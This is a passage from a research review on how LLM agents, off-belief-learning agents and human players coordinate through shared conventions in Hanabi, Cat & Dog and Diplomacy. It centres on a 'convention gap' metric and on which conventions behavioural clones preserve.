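*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) examines where coordination between different models breaks down, using a small version of Hanabi with three colors, three ranks and one life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 reached almost the same position as in the example at the start of this report. The yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, which was useless, and knew that card was a 1. It had just drawn a playable red 1.

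Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1", which pointed to both 1s in GPT-5.2's hand, and expected GPT-5.2 to notice the new card and play it. GPT-5.2 relied on the Good Touch Principle, a Hanabi convention that players hint only at cards the team still needs to play. It concluded that both 1s must be playable and played the older one, which lost the team's only life and left the final score at zero.

Good Touch is common among human players, and GPT-5.2 interpreted the hint as many of them would. Gemini 3 Pro broke the principle by hinting at a card that could no longer be played. The models' training text very likely covers Good Touch, but a model that knows a convention may not follow it, or may not expect its partner to. Hayler and colleagues report that mismatches of this kind were a major cause of failure in the small version of Hanabi.

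Cat & Dog makes the problem easier to see. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that nothing favored either light code, then decided that "on" would usually mean the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, thought that "on" naturally meant the dog. Newer models were not reliably better. At the highest reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol only 11%. GPT-5.2 had removed it about 75% of the time, but only about 5% when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It apparently expected the copy to share its idea of what was natural, but Hayler and colleagues found no such consistency.

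Language models pick up some human habits of communication. In the Hint-Guess game, one player shows a card from their own hand to point out a card in their partner's. Suppose the partner holds a red 1 and a blue 2, and you hold a red 1 and a green 3. You would show the green 3 to point out the blue 2, because showing your red 1 would obviously point to your partner's red 1. Models that chose their moves one at a time solved such puzzles about as well as people, with the same strategies. Models that wrote a program to play the game did badly because they used arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order.

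The researchers then gave all the models a short written principle to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. Every pairing of four models then scored exactly 5 points in Cat & Dog, in five games per pairing. In a ten-round version, where partners could have used the early rounds to agree on a code, the principle lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's score from 95.8 points to 50, because the model took the safe option in every round. Hayler and colleagues point out that OBL would have the same problem, since it ignores any code that forms during play. In the small version of Hanabi, the principle did not raise scores.

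### Language models in Diplomacy

DORA is the closest thing in Diplomacy to an agent built without human data, and it did poorly against people. Language models can already write English, but they don't automatically negotiate like human players. Li and colleagues gave three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters the board and conversation from 1,000 moments in human games and asked each to write the next message. Another model labeled the replies with the same eight tactics used in their study of human messages, and the researchers compared how often each tactic appeared.

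Magistral, the largest of the three models, came closest to the human mix of messages. A version of Llama trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs was the furthest from it, and differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information about other players. All three handled reassurance and personal thoughts poorly. Fine-tuning them on 18,420 messages from players who went on to gain supply centers brought all three closer to the human mix, and the Llama model changed the most. The models are small and wrote single messages without continuing the game, so the study can't show whether a more human style wins games.

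The language models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* played complete full-press games without special training, whereas DipLLM learned from search with an anchor policy. A model with 24 billion parameters could finish games, and larger models generally did better. But the other players were also language models, so the results do not show whether people would trust such an agent or be able to coordinate with it.

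## Which Hanabi conventions agents share with people

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost a game because they read one hint differently, but the cause is rarely so clear from a final score. Two teams can both average 20 points while relying on different conventions, or on hardly any. The *convention gap* measures reliance on conventions more directly. Fukushima and colleagues used it to get the 26.2-point figure for human pairs mentioned earlier.

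### How the gap works

Each time someone plays a card, a program calculates the chance that the play fails, given the hints so far and the cards the player can see. The gap is the average of these chances minus the share of plays that actually failed:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the literal chance that play *i* fails, and $y_i$ is 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded.

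In an example from the paper, hints have shown that a player's card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and a blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile.

| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Unseen copies | Playable now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
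| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The card is equally likely to be any of the eight unseen copies, and three of them are playable, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in such positions failed only 10% of the time, the gap between the literal and actual failure rates for these plays would be 52.5 percentage points.

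The player's other cards carry no hints in this example. When they do, the program counts every possible hand. If hints identify another card as the last unseen red 2, for instance, this one can't be a red 2. Without this count, the gap for human pairs would rise from 26.2 to 28.2 points.

### What a nonzero gap proves

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what they have seen and heard in the game, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its color or rank meets the last condition. In about two million simulated plays with such partners, the gap was −0.01 points.

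If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap proves that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some further way, but not that the two players shared a convention. A partner who prefers to hint at playable cards produces a positive gap for anyone who tends to play hinted cards. Chatting during the game would also produce one, and the hanab.live records can't rule that out.

The size of the gap also doesn't measure skill. A player who plays a card only when certain it is playable has a gap of zero, however much the partner's hints conveyed.

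### People with people, and people with agents

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| – with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| – with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| – with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Pairs of rule-based agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

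In human pairs, the card that looked safest from the literal hints would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the card people played. This suggests that people used information beyond the literal hints, though the gap alone doesn't prove it.

The rule-based agents were seven simple programs, and 82% of their plays were certain to succeed. Their near-zero gap mostly reflects this caution, so it is weak evidence about agents in general.

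The games between people and agents come from an earlier study in which 228 participants played 2,040 games, each with a randomly chosen agent as partner. The Outer agent gives hints that tell the person something they don't already know. The Intentional agent chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. The Full agent does the same, and also treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

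People took similar literal risks with all three agents, but their plays failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. When a person played a card right after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time if the hint came from Outer and 8% if it came from Full. People apparently treated a hint as an invitation to play, whichever partner gave it. The difference is not due to different people meeting different agents, because all 22 participants who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full.

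Two participants made 53% of the human plays, but giving every participant equal weight lowers the overall gap only from 16.4 to 14.6 points. The difference between human pairs and people with AI partners is harder to interpret because the two sets of games come from different websites and different kinds of players.

### Off-belief agents, level by level

Fukushima and colleagues also measured agents trained with five levels of off-belief learning. The first-level agent takes hints literally, and each later agent builds on the level below. Each agent played 1,000 games with a copy of itself.

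| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The higher levels make plays that look riskier than level 1's but fail less often. The gap between how risky plays look and how often they fail is larger for people than for any level, but level 5 scores higher, averaging 24.16 points to the human pairs' 18.52.

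*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) looks for the source of the gap by sorting plays according to the partner's last move, the hints the card had received, how long ago those hints came, and the card's position in the hand.

Three quarters of level 5's gap comes from playing a card immediately after the partner hints its color. The hint doesn't give the rank, so on a literal reading 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do. People have almost the same gap here (40.9 points, against 40.3 for level 5). Both treat a color hint as a sign that the card is playable, as in the earlier example where a partner says "red" and points to one card. The agents reached this convention without any human games.

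Fukushima and Puphal compared people with the five levels of agents in 21 situations that were common enough in every group. They set aside 11 in which people had a larger gap than every level. In the other ten, the average difference between people and agents was 15.9 points at level 1 and 4.1 points at level 2. People were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. Excluding the 11 situations explains some of this resemblance, but level 2 is still enough to reproduce several common human conventions.

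### Hints that point to another card

People differ most from the agents when they play a card after a hint about a different card. Fukushima and Puphal call this indirect reference, and players on hanab.live learn it from a written guide. According to H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a player who gives a hint to play a card promises that it is playable now, or that the team holds any lower cards of its color still missing from the stack. Players look for the missing cards among their hinted cards first. If they find none, they play their unhinted cards, starting with the newest, in a move called a *finesse*.

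Suppose the red stack has reached 1, the other stacks are empty, and your partner hints "3", pointing to one card in the middle of your hand. No 3 is playable yet, but the hint makes sense as a play signal if that card is the red 3 and your newest card is the red 2. So you play your newest card, even though no hint has pointed to it.

| Play comes right after | Share of human plays | Human gap | Share of level 5 plays | Level 5 gap |
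|---|---|---|---|---|
| A color hint at another card | 2.6% | +61.3 | 0.3% | +13.7 |
| A rank hint at another card | 1.3% | +41.1 | 0.2% | +10.3 |

The clearest example is when a player plays a card that no hint has touched, right after a color hint about another card. In 193 such plays by people, the chance of failure based on the literal content of the hints averaged 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed.

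Fukushima and Puphal link this pattern to the finesse, which fits the rank hints but not the color hints. In a two-player game, a red hint touches every red card in the recipient's hand, so an untouched card can't be the missing red 2. Some other convention must explain the plays after color hints. One candidate from H-Group's guide is the "trash push", in which a hint at a useless card means the player should play the card to its left. Two-player teams also have other written systems, such as Referential Sieve, which willflame14 documents.

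The agents barely use conventions of indirect reference. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express such hints, because an agent at each level interprets a hint only as an agent one level below would have meant it. The agents' low use of these conventions also held in the public games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, where the gaps for indirect reference were 48.9 points after color hints and 39.9 after rank hints. Those games came from the same website, so they confirm the pattern only for that community.

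Indirect reference is rare and contributes only about 2 of the 26 points in the human gap, but it is the clearest known case of a human convention that agents trained without human data did not find.

### Blocking conventions

A large gap doesn't necessarily mean a convention is worth many points. To measure its value, Fukushima and Puphal made level 5 agents take their next-best move whenever they were about to make certain kinds of play. Blocking any common move disrupts a game, so the researchers also blocked plays at random for comparison. Every version played the same 1,000 decks.

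| Blocked plays | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Playing a card immediately after a color hint at it | −2.03 |
| Ever playing a card identified only by color hints | −5.77 |
| The category that contributes most to the gap | −0.39 |
| The same number of plays as in that category, at random | −0.27 |
| The eight biggest categories, one at a time (sum of the losses) | −0.77 |
| The same eight categories all at once | −1.84 |

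When the researchers blocked only the immediate response to a color hint, the agents mostly played the card a turn later, so the hint kept its meaning and they lost points through the delay. Blocking a single category therefore lowered scores only slightly more than random interference did, while blocking eight at once removed the alternatives. The agents couldn't retrain, so these figures probably overstate each convention's value. The researchers could not test indirect reference this way because level 5 hardly ever uses it.

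Two agents can score lower when only one of them uses a convention than when neither does. When level 5 played with level 1, it kept treating level 1's color hints as signals to play. These plays failed 13.3% of the time instead of 0.8%. The pair averaged 19.33 points, while two level 1 agents averaged 21.09.

### What clones keep

These results matter for human-regularized agents because a penalty for departing from the human clone can't preserve a convention the clone has lost. In an appendix to the same paper, Fukushima and Puphal tested which conventions clones keep.

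The researchers trained two clones with identical networks and training settings, one on 1,700 of the public hanab.live games and the other on about as many games between copies of level 5. If the clone of level 5 kept its source's conventions while the human clone lost some, a small dataset alone would not explain the loss. Before training, the researchers registered their predictions, including that the human clone would keep the response to color hints but lose indirect reference and plays of unhinted cards.

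When paired with a copy of itself, the human clone scored zero in every game, and the clone of level 5 scored zero in 97.2% of games. The researchers therefore paired each clone with a level 5 agent for 500 games and measured only the clone's plays. Some plays count in more than one row of the table, since people often play an unhinted card after a hint about another card.

| Situation | Human pairs | Level 5 pairs | Human clone with level 5 |
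|---|---|---|---|
| Newest card, right after a color hint at it | about +51 | +56.8 | +59.9 |
| After a color hint at another card | +61.3 | +13.7 | −5.7 |
| After a rank hint at another card | +41.1 | +10.3 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | +48.8 | +23.5 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | +43.2 | +18.3 | −17.6 |

The clone followed the common convention but apparently not the rare ones. It still played unhinted cards, but in the wrong situations. When it played its newest card without a hint, the play failed 95.5% of the time.

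The clone of level 5 largely kept its source's pattern, with a correlation of 0.93 across situations. Larger clones matched level 5 more closely. One trained on 20,000 games reached a correlation of 0.97 and an overall gap of 21.2 points, close to level 5's 21.7.

Fukushima and Puphal conclude that a convention's survival depends on how often it appears in the data, not on the size of its gap. Each kind of unhinted play made up only 0.7% to 1.1% of plays in the public games, which gave the clone roughly 300 to 450 examples of each.

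The choice of partner weakens this conclusion, because level 5 almost never hints at one card to get another played. A clone that had learned indirect reference perfectly would misread level 5's hints and lose lives, as would a person who relied on it. Fukushima and Puphal point out that the clone of level 5 did better on unhinted newest cards with the same partner (+2.6 points), but that clone had learned from level 5 and so had no human conventions to misapply. The test shows that the human clone's conventions fail with level 5, but not whether the clone failed to learn human conventions or its partner didn't share them. Pairing the clone with people, or with a stronger human-like agent, would help distinguish the two.

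The clone also learned from much less data than the clones used in human-regularized agents. Hu and colleagues trained piKL3's anchor on almost 140 times as many games. Fukushima and Puphal did not test that anchor or Dizdarević and colleagues' human proxies, and their results suggest that a clone trained on more data would preserve more conventions.

If an anchor did lack a convention, search would be unlikely to recover it. Suppose the clone assigns a probability of 5% to a finesse play and 60% to a discard. With λ at 2, a typical value in piKL3's player model, the play would have to be worth about 5 points more than the discard to become equally likely, but a successful play scores only one point. The search would also underestimate the play's value, because its beliefs about the hidden cards come from games between copies of the clone.

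### A taught system

Most of the human evidence comes from players who learned their conventions from the same guide. H-Group has played together since 2016 and agrees on its conventions before a game starts. In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) describes learning the system in 2020 and says that fixing the meaning of ordinary hints removed most of the guesswork.

Players evidently arrive with a shared system instead of building one over time. In the hanab.live games, near-strangers had a gap of 22.1 points, compared with 26.6 for pairs with at least five games together. But Dizdarević and colleagues describe the system as a collection of techniques that players mix and adapt according to their strength. H-Group's *Intro & Warning* also says that the group sometimes revises old conventions or adds new ones, so an anchor trained on old games would keep the older versions.

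piKL3's games came from BoardGameArena, where, according to Board Game Arena, many players use different conventions and a table's creator can display which ones apply. A clone trained on all these tables learns the average of several systems, so a convention that only some tables use gets a low probability. That may be one more reason why piKL3 did worse with experts than other experts did.

Nobody has measured the convention gap for piKL3, Diplodocus or Cicero. For piKL3, the calculation would need only the records of its games with people. Diplomacy has no equivalent baseline, because its players see the whole board and have to guess each other's moves rather than their own cards.

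### Predicting a move and knowing a convention

Studies of human-regularized agents usually check whether an agent has kept human conventions by testing how well it predicts human moves. An agent can do well on this test and still lack a convention. In the public hanab.live games, indirect reference makes up about 1.9% of plays, and players play a card on a little over a third of their turns. A clone that got every indirect-reference play wrong would therefore lose only about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. The human proxies lost more accuracy than that during self-play, so they could have lost indirect reference entirely without this being clear from their overall accuracy.

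Predicting moves accurately also doesn't show that an agent can recognize when a convention applies. A clone learns that people tend to play their newest card after certain hints, but in the games it learns from, the partner usually intended that play. If a new partner gives the same hint for another reason, the clone may still play the card and lose a life. Cicero's clone had a similar weakness when Russia thanked it for an agreement it had never made.

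By that standard, though, people don't always know their own conventions either, since they kept playing the cards Outer hinted at although those plays often failed. Designers of an anchor can reasonably ask only that the clone give the right probabilities in situations where a convention matters, however rare, and that its plays there succeed with partners who use that convention. Average accuracy over all moves doesn't measure either of these.
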